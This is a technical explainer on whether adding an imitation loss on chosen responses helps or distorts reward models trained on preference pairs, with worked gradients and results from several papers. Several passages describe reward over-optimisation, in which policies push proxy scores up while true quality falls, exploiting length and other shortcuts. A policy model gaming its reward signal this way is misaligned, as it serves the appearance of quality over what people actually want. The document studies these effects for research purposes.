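# Imitation losses in preference learning: does copying the chosen response improve or distort the reward signal?

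## Preference pairs, reward models and the added imitation loss

Preference learning trains language models on comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and a training procedure turns many of these judgments into a numerical signal, the reward, which guides the further training of a model. The standard procedure fits the reward using a loss (a measure of error that training reduces) that compares the two responses. Some recipes add a second loss, which trains the same network to reproduce the preferred response word by word. Researchers have reported that this addition helps in some settings and hurts in others.

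### How a language model assigns probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes extremely small, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The negative log-probability of the example is 2.41, using natural logarithms, and it approaches zero as the probability of each token approaches 1.

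*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides the network that does this into two parts. The large part, or body, turns the text into a list of numbers called the hidden representation. The language head, a final matrix, then turns that representation into next-token probabilities. The body can also feed other heads, and its layers are called shared layers when two heads use them.

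### From preference pairs to a reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one as worse (the rejected response). The marks can come from sources such as human annotators or language models. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used about 91,000 pairs in which human annotators had picked the more helpful or the less harmful response, and built others from quality scores that GPT-4 had assigned. The marks are relative whatever their source, so if both answers to a sum are wrong, one of them still becomes the chosen response.

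A reward model is a network that gives a prompt and response a single number, meant to track how much people would prefer that response. Engineers usually build one from an existing language model. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, replaces the language head with a single linear layer called the reward head. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe uses only the output at the last token. Without a language head, an ordinary reward model cannot predict text, so anyone who wants to add an imitation loss has to keep the language head or put one back.

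Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It takes the probability that people prefer the chosen response to be 1 / (1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), where the two r's are the scores. The ranking loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

    L_rank = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. A few values show what follows from this.

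| Chosen score | Rejected score | Difference | Probability of preferring the chosen response | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 102 | 101 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The first two rows show that adding 100 to both scores does not change the ranking loss. A score of 102 is therefore not evidence of a good response unless we know how other responses to the same prompt score. The added constant can also differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. The last row shows that once the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, the ranking loss and its gradient are both close to zero.

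### What the score is for, and how it fails

Developers use a trained reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the language model, called the policy, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Most recipes subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

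Both uses seek out responses with high scores, including those scored high by mistake. If this goes too far, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to stand in for human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, optimised against the smaller models, and tracked the gold model's scores for the results.

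The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond that point a larger n makes the selected responses worse. Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning acted much like stopping training early, and did not measurably raise the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model. They caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

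If restraining the policy helps so little, a better reward model would be useful. Training on more data is the obvious way to get one, but the gains come slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The highest gold score reached with each model grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward models, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, multiplies the square root of the logarithm by only 1.4.

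Proponents of the imitation loss hope it will help a reward model learn more from the same preference pairs. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) recommend it in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, partly because it requires no extra data and no additional reward models to average with the first.

### The imitation loss and the mixture

The imitation loss is the negative log-probability of the chosen response:

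    L_imitation = −[log p(first token) + log p(second token) + ...]

with each probability conditional on the prompt and on the earlier tokens of the chosen response. Other papers call it the SFT (supervised fine-tuning), language modelling or NLL (negative log-likelihood) loss. It is the ordinary objective for training a language model to write, applied to one half of each pair.

The formula for the imitation loss does not include the rejected response. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of Australia, with "The capital is Canberra" as the chosen response and "The capital is Sydney" as the rejected one. If the network gives the chosen response a probability of 0.09, the imitation loss is 2.41. Replacing the rejected response with random letters, or with an answer better than the chosen one, would change neither the loss nor its effect on any of the network's parameters.

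The mixed loss is a weighted sum of the two:

    L = λ L_rank + μ L_imitation

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced this form in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, for a preliminary stage of reward-model training, with both weights set to 1. The coefficient μ is the imitation weight; Yang and colleagues write it as α and give the ranking loss the weight 1 − α. In *Reward Modeling*, Lambert describes an early verifier for school mathematics that was trained jointly with a next-token loss, and notes that the practice "did not continue as the default".

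The effect of μ depends on whether the imitation loss is summed or averaged over tokens, and on which text it covers. Take a chosen response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5. Its imitation loss is 69.3 if summed and 0.693 if averaged. The ranking loss of a pair with equal scores is also 0.693, so for such a pair, with both weights at 1, the summed imitation term is a hundred times the ranking term, while the averaged one is equal to it. In their mixture, Askell and colleagues trained the network to predict the whole context, including the prompt, and the formula in Cheng and colleagues also has a term for the prompt. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, that term carries no information about which is better.

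The ranking loss is low for any pair of scores that puts the chosen response far enough above the rejected one. The imitation loss falls only as the network becomes more likely to produce the exact words of the chosen response. "It's Canberra" is an equally good answer, but making it more likely doesn't reduce the imitation loss. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, raising the probability of the chosen wording lowers the combined probability of all other responses, including correct paraphrases.

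A harder case is one where both responses name the wrong city and annotators preferred the more courteous one. The ranking loss trains the network to score that response higher, which accurately reflects the annotators' preference, but the imitation loss trains it to write the wrong answer. The imitation loss keeps doing this after the scores are far apart and the ranking loss is almost zero, because a network can rank a response first while giving its exact wording a tiny probability.

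### Three places where the losses meet

The discussion so far has assumed a reward model with two heads. Cheng and colleagues show one shared body with a reward head that produces the score and a language head that predicts the tokens of the chosen response. In this arrangement, the imitation loss can change the score only by changing the shared layers that feed the reward head.

A second kind of reward model has no separate reward head and writes its judgement as text. The model in *GRAM* (2025) reads a prompt with two responses and is trained to maximize the log-probability of the verdict "A" when the first is better. Others, such as those in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), write a critique and then a score. Training a model to write "A" uses the same formula as an imitation loss, but the target is a verdict that depends on both responses. Here, imitation means also training the same network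 to write good answers. The language head is then used for both tasks, and learning to answer may help or hinder learning to judge.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If a policy π maximises reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model π_ref, then the reward of a response y to a prompt x must equal β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The first term is called the implicit reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ranking loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the prompt term cancels, and DPO is the ranking loss with implicit rewards in place of scores. With β at 0.1, a policy that raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and that of the rejected one by 2 has implicit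 rewards of 0.5 and 0.2, a difference of 0.3. A policy that lowers them by 5 and 8 has implicit rewards of −0.5 and −0.8, which also differ by 0.3.

DPO's loss is the same for those two policies, though the second has become less likely to write either response, whereas an imitation loss differs between them. In DPO, the imitation loss acts directly on the score, because the implicit reward includes the log-probability of the chosen response. The link is much less direct in the two-headed model, so a result from one setting need not hold in the other. Over-optimisation, however, also occurs in DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality and found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described DPO and related methods.

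### Two expectations

One view is that the imitation loss preserves a pretrained model's useful knowledge of language, much of which a few thousand binary labels might otherwise overwrite with shortcuts. Askell and colleagues hypothesize that a network trained on the ranking loss alone tends to pick up "trivial" features, such as text length or the frequency of certain tokens, and that predicting text forces it to use more substantive ones. Yang and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism, in which a new reward head starts from random values and training it distorts the underlying representation unless a text-generation loss preserves it.

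The rival view is that imitation rewards resemblance to responses already seen. It gets some support from Razin and colleagues, who found that implicit reward models rely on superficial cues in the wording. Raising the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. Their models were trained on the ranking loss without any added imitation, so the finding shows a weakness of scores made from token probabilities and applies only indirectly to a two-headed model. Cheng and colleagues built one reward model on LLaMA, a pretrained language model, and another on Alpaca, which is LLaMA after further training to imitate 52,000 responses from a GPT-3 model. They were surprised that the Alpaca version ranked responses less accurately, and they suggest that over-fitting to the imitated text may have reduced its accuracy. But that imitation came before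 the preference training and used a different set of responses, so the result is weak evidence about a mixed loss.

Both views could be true, since one network could keep its knowledge of language and still favour familiar wording, in proportions that depend on μ. But they predict different results. If preservation dominates, the mixed loss should raise out-of-distribution accuracy (how often a reward model picks the better response on prompts and responses unlike its training data), and true quality under best-of-n sampling should start to fall only at a larger n. If resemblance dominates, accuracy should hold up on responses phrased like the chosen ones but drop when good answers use unfamiliar wording, and the model should be noticeably more accurate on its training pairs than on held-out pairs.

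## How an imitation loss changes the reward score through shared layers

In a two-headed model, an imitation loss can change the reward score only through the shared layers, whether it preserves useful knowledge or favours familiar wording.

### One training step

Take the question about Australia's capital, with "The capital is Canberra" as the chosen response and "The capital is Sydney" as the rejected one. The training program joins the prompt to each response and runs the two texts through the shared layers, which turn every token into a hidden representation. In an ordinary left-to-right language model, each representation draws only on its own token and the ones before it. The last representation therefore has the whole response behind it. In the simplest design, the reward head multiplies it by a list of weights, w, to get the score:

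    r = w · h_last

Cheng and colleagues found that averaging the representations of all tokens, taking their maximum, or using an added end-of-sentence marker gave lower accuracy than using the last ordinary token. They suspect that the marker did badly because LLaMA's pretraining had not included it.

The language head processes only the chosen text. For example, it uses the representation at "is" to compute a probability for "Canberra", which goes into the imitation loss.

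The program then computes a gradient for each loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and moves the parameters the opposite way. For the ranking loss, with h_chosen and h_rejected as the last-token representations, the gradients are:

    s = 1 / (1 + exp(r_chosen − r_rejected))

    for w:            −s (h_chosen − h_rejected)
    for h_chosen:     −s w
    for h_rejected:   +s w

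The factor s is the probability the model gives to the wrong ordering. It is 0.378 when the chosen response scores 0.5 higher than the rejected one and 0.007 when it scores 5 higher. The ranking gradient changes the reward head's weights and passes back into the shared layers, where it pushes the two responses' representations apart along w.

The imitation gradient reaches the shared layers through the language head. For each token, it starts as the difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot vector for the actual next token, then passes back through the language head's matrix. The imitation loss does not depend on the reward head's weights, so its derivative with respect to them is exactly zero, however large the imitation coefficient.

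The shared layers apply the same parameters at every position and to every text, so an imitation update that makes "Canberra" more likely after "The capital is" also shifts the last-token representations of both the chosen and rejected responses, which changes both reward scores. This happens even though the imitation loss may not act directly on the last-token representation that the reward head reads, because the last token of the chosen response has no next token to predict unless the recipe adds an end marker.

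Suppose the representation has just two components and w is (1, −1). If the chosen response has the representation (0.8, 0.3) and the rejected one (0.4, 0.4), their scores are 0.5 and 0. An imitation step might move these representations to (0.9, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.5). The scores are now 0.3 and −0.1, so the gap has narrowed from 0.5 to 0.4 and the ranking loss has risen from 0.47 to 0.51, although w is the same as before. A different step could just as well have widened the gap. For a small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the imitation loss contributes:

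    change in gap ≈ −η μ (∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected) · ∇L_imitation

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the shared parameters. Since the two responses often share a topic, a style and many of their words, much of the imitation gradient may move both scores together and leave the gap as it was.

If the shared layers are frozen, the imitation gradient can change only the language head, so it doesn't affect the score. One of Yang and colleagues' baselines freezes these layers and trains only the reward head. Most of their other runs use LoRA, which keeps the pretrained matrices fixed and trains small matrices added to them. In those runs, the imitation gradient affects the score by changing the added matrices.

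Over many steps, the imitation loss also affects the reward head indirectly. The gradient for the head's weights w contains h_chosen − h_rejected, so once imitation has changed the representations, the ranking loss trains w on different inputs.

### The size of each loss

How much each gradient changes the shared layers depends on the imitation weight and on whether the code sums or averages the token losses. If the chosen response scores 0.5 higher than the rejected one, the ranking loss is 0.47. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens with an average imitation loss of 1.2 nats (natural-log units), which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.3 per token. The imitation loss is then 240 if summed and 1.2 if averaged.

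| Imitation weight | Summed term | Relative to ranking loss | Averaged term | Relative to ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 506 times | 1.2 | 2.5 times |
| 0.1 | 24 | 51 times | 0.12 | 0.25 times |
| 0.001 | 0.24 | 0.5 times | 0.0012 | 0.0025 times |

With a weight of 0.001, the imitation loss affects training substantially if the code sums over tokens, but has almost no effect if it averages. Dividing an averaged weight by the number of tokens in a response gives the equivalent summed weight, but no single conversion works for a whole dataset because responses differ in length. With summing, a 400-token response has twice the weight of a 200-token response in the imitation loss, while each pair still contributes one comparison to the ranking loss.

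The imitation loss also depends on whether the code trains on prompt tokens. If it does, and a 600-token conversation precedes the 200-token response, three quarters of the predicted tokens belong to the prompt. Summing the token losses adds the prompt's loss to the response's, while averaging them gives the response only a quarter of the weight.

These ratios compare losses, but the parameters are updated by gradients, and part of the imitation loss produces gradients that cancel on average. Suppose half of the chosen responses to similar prompts open with "Sure" and half with "Certainly". A network that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 every time, but the gradients for the two words point in opposite directions and cancel on average. So a summed loss of 240 can stay high late in training while its average gradient is small.

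The effect also depends on the optimiser. Yang and colleagues train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. The reward head receives only the ranking gradient, so its steps stay about the usual size even if the imitation term is 500 times larger. The shared layers receive the sum of both gradients, so a dominant imitation gradient leaves the ranking gradient with little effect on them. At very high imitation weights, the result should resemble a reward head on top of an ordinary language model fine-tuned on the chosen responses. Such a model may still rank responses fairly well, so decent accuracy doesn't prove that the two losses were balanced.

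### What the published weights mean

Askell and colleagues used a weight of 1 in their preliminary stage, which trained on millions of comparisons from public websites, and kept it when they fine-tuned on smaller datasets. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) adopted the same term and also set its weight, β_rm, to 1, but they trained on human preferences without the preliminary stage. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Cheng and colleagues tried weights of 0.1 and 1, both in general training and when adapting a reward model to a domain such as business or entertainment.

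| Recipe | Training stage | Imitation weight | Summed or averaged over tokens | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Preference pre-training and later fine-tuning | 1 | Not stated for the mixture | Included |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reward model training | 1 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cheng and colleagues | General and domain-specific fine-tuning | 0.1 and 1 | Summed in the formula | Included in the formula |
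| Yang and colleagues | Reward model training | 0.01, or 0.001 with a linear reward head, on a modified loss | Summed in the formula | Left out of the formula |

In separate experiments that trained models by imitation alone, Askell and colleagues summed the loss over tokens during training and left out the prompt, because training on response tokens only "improved performance significantly". When they mixed imitation and ranking losses, they kept the prompt in. If they also summed over tokens for the mixture, a text of 1,000 tokens at 1.2 nats each would have an imitation loss of 1,200, compared with a ranking loss below 1. If they averaged, the imitation loss would be 1.2.

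The formula in Cheng and colleagues contains sums, but formulas in papers often leave out a division that the code performs. Their domain-specific responses are about 140 words long, or very roughly 190 tokens, close to the example above. If the formula is taken literally, a weight of 1 would make the imitation term hundreds of times larger than the ranking loss. Yet in general training, that weight lowered accuracy on their main test by little more than a percentage point. This fits averaging somewhat better than summing, but because of how optimisers like AdamW behave, it doesn't rule out summing.

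Yang and colleagues changed the loss itself. They were also testing DPO-style losses on the language head and wanted one weight to suit all of them, so they put the log-probability through the same function that DPO uses:

    L = −log σ(β log π(chosen response | prompt)),   β = 0.1

Here σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and π is the probability that the language head gives the response. For the 200-token response, log π is −240, so the expression inside σ is −24 and the loss is almost exactly 24. For responses this unlikely, the modified loss is the ordinary imitation loss multiplied by β. With a weight of 0.01, the modified loss contributes 0.24, the same as the ordinary summed loss with a weight of 0.001. This agrees with the reported tuning, in which the ordinary loss worked about as well with a weight of 0.001.

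The example also shows that the nominal weights are a poor guide to the relative size of the imitation terms. The weight of 1 in Askell and colleagues is a hundred times the 0.01 in Yang and colleagues. But for the chosen response in the example, with the prompt ignored, the weighted terms differ by a factor of a thousand (240 to 0.24) if Askell and colleagues summed, or five (1.2 to 0.24) if they averaged. Yang and colleagues found that raising their weight to 0.1 was too much, but at that weight their imitation term was about five times the example's ranking loss. Their finding doesn't mean that 0.1 is too high in another recipe.

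Similar formulas can have quite different second terms. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model for images in which a reward head and a language head share layers, with a language weight of 0.7. The language head learns to write critiques, 200,000 of which came from GPT-5, so it imitates explanations of judgements rather than preferred responses. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) weights its two losses by 1 − α and α, as Yang and colleagues do, but its α multiplies a consistency term computed with next-token probabilities from a separate language model. That model learns by imitation, but in the main version it shares no layers with the reward model, so its imitation gradient cannot reach the score. The paper also explores a variant in which the two models share a body and train together.

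### A recipe without a control

Zheng and colleagues give an unusually full account of reward models trained with the added loss. They trained an English model, starting from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, on 160,000 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a Chinese model on 30,000 pairs labelled by professional annotators. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, roughly one pass through the data. They kept β_rm at 1 throughout, and without a run at 0 for comparison, we cannot tell what the loss contributed. They also do not report λ, the weight on the ranking loss, so even the nominal ratio between the two losses is unknown.

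Their printed formula has a further problem. In the notation used here, it reads:

    L = λ L_rank + β_rm log p(chosen response)

The printed formula for the imitation loss is missing a minus sign before the logarithm, so minimising it makes the chosen response less likely. If the response's log-probability falls from −240 to −250, the loss also falls by 10, and it has no lower bound because a log-probability can fall without limit. The paper's text describes the opposite, a term that lets the model "imitate the preferred response". The missing sign is almost certainly a misprint. The equation just before it, for the ranking loss alone, lacks its minus sign too, and accuracy on the paper's validation data rose steadily during training, which would be surprising if the shared layers had been unlearning the chosen responses at full weight. Any code based on the formula still needs the sign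 corrected.

Zheng and colleagues looked at the test pairs on which a reward model and the annotators disagreed most, and found errors that bear on the case for imitation. In the Chinese pairs, the response with the higher reward was notably longer than the one people preferred, and tended to contain invented facts. The English model gave low scores to responses that admitted a lack of information. In one pair, the user wanted a recipe for Kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. The model scored a response that called it a kind of porridge above one that asked the user for more details, which the annotators preferred.

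An imitation loss weight of 1 did not remove the length shortcut that Askell and colleagues had hoped imitation would prevent. It may have reduced the shortcut, but only a run without imitation could show that. The researchers also picked these cases because they were the worst disagreements.

Accuracy improved much more slowly after about 200 training steps, when it was already comparable to that of the full run. But when Zheng and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the 200-step model, the results were unsatisfactory, and they concluded that accuracy alone is an insufficient test of a reward model. The later steps changed something useful that the ordering of pairs didn't show. The cause could be the imitation loss, which can keep falling after the ordering has settled, or continued training on the ranking loss, which changes the sizes of the score gaps that reinforcement learning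 uses.

Any changes that imitation made to the shared layers also carried over to the critic, because Zheng and colleagues initialised it from the trained reward model. The critic is a network that estimates future reward from a partly written response during reinforcement learning. The policies still over-optimised the reward. With the standard algorithm, rewards rose without a matching improvement in judgements by people and GPT-4, and the collapsed policies wrote longer responses.

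### When the two gradients conflict

A large imitation weight does the most damage to the ranking loss when the two gradients point in opposing directions. The usual measure of this is their cosine similarity on the shared layers:

    cosine = (g_rank · g_imitation) / (|g_rank| |g_imitation|)

It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. With a ranking weight of 1, a small step of gradient descent on the shared layers lowers the ranking loss only if

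    |g_rank| + μ |g_imitation| × cosine > 0

Suppose the imitation gradient is 20 times as long as the ranking gradient and the cosine between them is −0.1, a mild conflict. At an imitation weight of 0.1, updates to the shared layers lower the ranking loss at 80% of the rate they would without imitation. At a weight of 0.5, the two effects cancel. At a weight of 1, these updates raise the ranking loss as fast as they would otherwise have lowered it. Updates to the reward head still lower it, because only the ranking gradient acts there.

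As the chosen response's lead grows from 0.5 to 5 during training, the factor s in the ranking gradient shrinks 56-fold. If nothing else changes, the imitation weight at which the two effects cancel drops from 0.5 to about 0.009, so a weight of 0.1, which did little harm earlier, now narrows the gap. The narrower gap strengthens the ranking gradient again, until the two effects balance. Where the gradients conflict, imitation therefore limits how far apart the scores can move, and a higher weight lowers that limit.

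Whether the imitation and reward losses conflict depends on why people preferred the response. If they chose a solution because its conclusion followed from its steps, predicting the conclusion and judging it require much of the same information. But if they chose it because it was brief, the reward head needs a representation of length, which is of limited use for predicting the next word.

*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) uses the cosine between the two losses' gradients to detect when an added loss stops helping the main one. It proves that its method at least converges to critical points of the main task, where the main loss has zero gradient. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) adds that a cosine of 1 doesn't help, because the added task then teaches the same features as the main one. On that view,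 the best value lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Both papers study multi-task training in general, so their advice may not fully apply to reward models.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a failed attempt to make the reward model and the policy one network with several heads. One hope was that joint training would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation by the policy. But the policy needed 2 million episodes of training, and there were at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward model, so training both together meant repeating the labels many times, which led to overfitting. A mixed loss avoids that problem because both terms use the same pairs on the same pass. However, its terms are imbalanced in another way, since each pair provides only one comparison but hundreds of tokens to predict.

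The multi-task rule can also give the wrong advice when the imitation loss acts as a regulariser, a term meant to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. In a small dataset, the chosen responses might happen to be longer. The ranking gradient would then strengthen any feature that tracks length, and an imitation gradient that weakened this feature would have a negative cosine with it. Under the rule, a developer should reduce or drop the imitation loss, even though it might be improving accuracy on new pairs. A better test would compare the imitation gradient with the ranking gradient computed on held-out pairs, ideally ones in which the better response is shorter.

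## Imitation during preference pre-training and when moving to new preferences

Training a reward model on one set of preferences and then on another gives a fairly direct test of whether imitation helps with new pairs. A developer measures how quickly the model learns the second set and how much of the first it forgets. Askell and colleagues mainly measured the learning, and Cheng and colleagues measured both. They found conflicting effects of imitation in the earlier stage.

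### Pre-training on public votes and edits

Askell and colleagues wanted reward models that need few human labels. Before the final training on a small preference set, they added a stage called preference model pre-training, which uses judgments people have already made in public. They took 5.8 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, ranked mainly by upvotes. Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit comments, also ranked by votes, and 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, with the restored text counted as better. They trained the network for one pass over each dataset.

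The extra stage helped most when labels were scarce. With 500 pairs for the final training, it clearly raised average accuracy for models above roughly 1 billion parameters and did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the gain for large models was smaller.

These gains depended on the imitation loss. In an appendix, Askell and colleagues compared four versions of the pre-training stage:

| Pre-training loss | Ranking weight | Imitation weight | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
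|---|---|---|---|
| None (stage skipped) | – | – | Baseline |
| Ranking only | 1 | 0 | Above the baseline with few fine-tuning pairs, below it with more |
| Imitation only | 0 | 1 | About the same as the baseline |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Consistently above the baseline and above imitation only |

The plotted results are for pre-training on Reddit, followed by fine-tuning on either pairs of summaries ranked by human workers or HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of which continuation of a described event makes most sense. Other datasets gave similar results. Since imitation alone had almost no effect, the benefit of the mixture cannot come simply from training on more text.

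The comparison tests imitation only during pre-training, because all four networks used the mixed loss, with both weights at 1, in fine-tuning. This may have put the ranking-only network at a disadvantage. Its ability to predict text probably declined during pre-training, since nothing in that stage maintained it. The network would then start fine-tuning with a higher imitation loss than the others, and much of the gradient from a small dataset would go into restoring its text prediction. Fine-tuning all four networks on the ranking loss alone would have shown how much this matters.

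The network also probably imitated more than just the preferred text. Askell and colleagues found that pre-training transferred better if they first turned each ranked pair into two labelled ones. If text A had beaten text B, they ranked "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A", and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B". They used this format for pre-training unless they stated otherwise, and the appendix on imitation mentions no exception. Since the imitation loss covers the higher-ranked sequence in each pair, the network would have learned to write both "GOOD: A" and "BAD: B", that is, both texts, each after its correct label. Most later recipes instead copy the chosen response and ignore the rejected one.

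### Why ranking alone might transfer badly

Askell and colleagues hypothesize that the ranking-only network transferred poorly because it relied on "trivial" features such as length and token frequency. They did not test this, though they could have measured how strongly each network's scores correlated with length.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, made that measurement for the ranking loss. They trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, with no imitation term. Very early in training, accuracy on held-out pairs was 82% when the preferred answer was the longer one and only 57% when it was the shorter one. This supports the first half of the hypothesis, that a model trained only on ranking learns to use length first. With more training pairs, accuracy rose steadily where the preferred answer was shorter and held up where it was longer.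 Larger models also tended to rely less on length. So more ranking data can reduce the reliance on length without any imitation.

Ranking-only pre-training also transferred well in these experiments. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without it on human preference sets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. One of their tests, OffsetBias, contains rejected responses that look good but are wrong or off-topic. After adjustment for length and formatting, pre-training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on this test by 7.7, 1.3 and 2.3 percentage points for the three sets. The 72-billion-parameter model gained 6.6 and 0.8 points on the smaller sets and lost 0.4 on the largest. The benefit mostly shrank as fine-tuning data grew, but unlike in Askell and colleagues' experiments, accuracy did not generally fall below the baseline.

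The choice of forum may explain some of the difference. When Wang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 800,000 pairs from each source, the Stack Exchange model scored 76.7% on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the Reddit model scored 59.5%. Askell and colleagues' plotted ablation used Reddit. Quantity alone doesn't make up for poor pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined nearly all the popular open preference datasets and got a worse reward model than from its own curated mixture. The fine-tuning loss also differed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned with only the ranking loss, so their network didn't have to recover its text prediction. They did not try a mixed loss, so imitation might have improved their results further.

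Another possible explanation is that the network has to unlearn the forum's preferences. Askell and colleagues studied this with an artificial task in which 676 two-letter symbols had a random ranking. They pre-trained networks on copies of the ranking scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, then fine-tuned them on the original. The more scrambled the copy, the more fine-tuning data the network needed, and beyond some point pre-training was worse than no pre-training. Length and word frequency can hardly explain this, because the symbols have neither. A ranking-only network trained on Reddit votes could have had the same problem. The mixed network was trained on the same votes, but imitation may have kept its scores closer together and left it less to unlearn. The four-way comparison cannot distinguish this explanation from the one about trivial features.

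### From general to specialised preferences

A reward model can also lose old preferences as it learns new ones. *FLoRA* (2025) calls this "catastrophic reward forgetting" and demonstrates it with a simulated robot that had learned to close a drawer. After fine-tuning on a few preferences about style, the reward model gave high scores only in a narrow region, and a policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side of the drawer.

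Cheng and colleagues looked for ways to prevent such losses in language models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the roughly 91,000 helpful and harmless pairs, then on preferences from one of four domains. To create the domain preferences, they asked ChatGPT to answer 13,000 questions as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and a poet. In each domain, they paired the answer from the matching role with the other three and with an ordinary answer, and always marked the matching one as better, which gave 52,000 pairs per domain. These preferences are mostly about style, because the talk-show host's answer, for example, is always preferred in the entertainment domain, whether or not it answers the question well.

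For the general stage, they tried imitation weights of 0, 0.1 and 1. The network had no training on pairs from the last two test sets in this table, which contain answers to web-search questions (WebGPT) and answers scored by GPT-4 (GPT-4-LLM):

| Imitation weight in general training | Helpful | Harmless | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.00% | 72.53% | 64.02% | 90.81% |
| 0.1 | 72.10% | 72.23% | 59.29% | 87.74% |
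| 1 | 71.21% | 71.75% | 57.77% | 90.33% |

Both weights lowered accuracy on all four sets. Cheng and colleagues write that accuracy fell everywhere as the weight rose, but on GPT-4-LLM the higher weight lowered it less than the lower weight did. The largest loss by far, about six points, was on WebGPT. That set has at most 980 test pairs, which implies a standard error of about 1.6 points for each figure, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. If imitation mainly preserved general knowledge, it should have helped on the two unfamiliar sets. The harm nearly disappeared when the researchers made the training data more varied by adding WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM pairs to the general stage. A weight of 1 then lowered accuracy by about a point at most on any set.

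For the domain stage, they started from the general model trained without imitation and tried the same three weights. The averages over the four domains at the end of training were:

| Imitation weight in domain training | Domain accuracy | Helpful and harmless | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before domain training | Not reported | 72.8% | 64.0% | 90.8% |
| 0 | 83.1% | 72.0% | 60.7% | 85.4% |
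| 0.1 | 82.9% | 72.1% | 60.7% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 72.4% | 61.6% | 84.8% |

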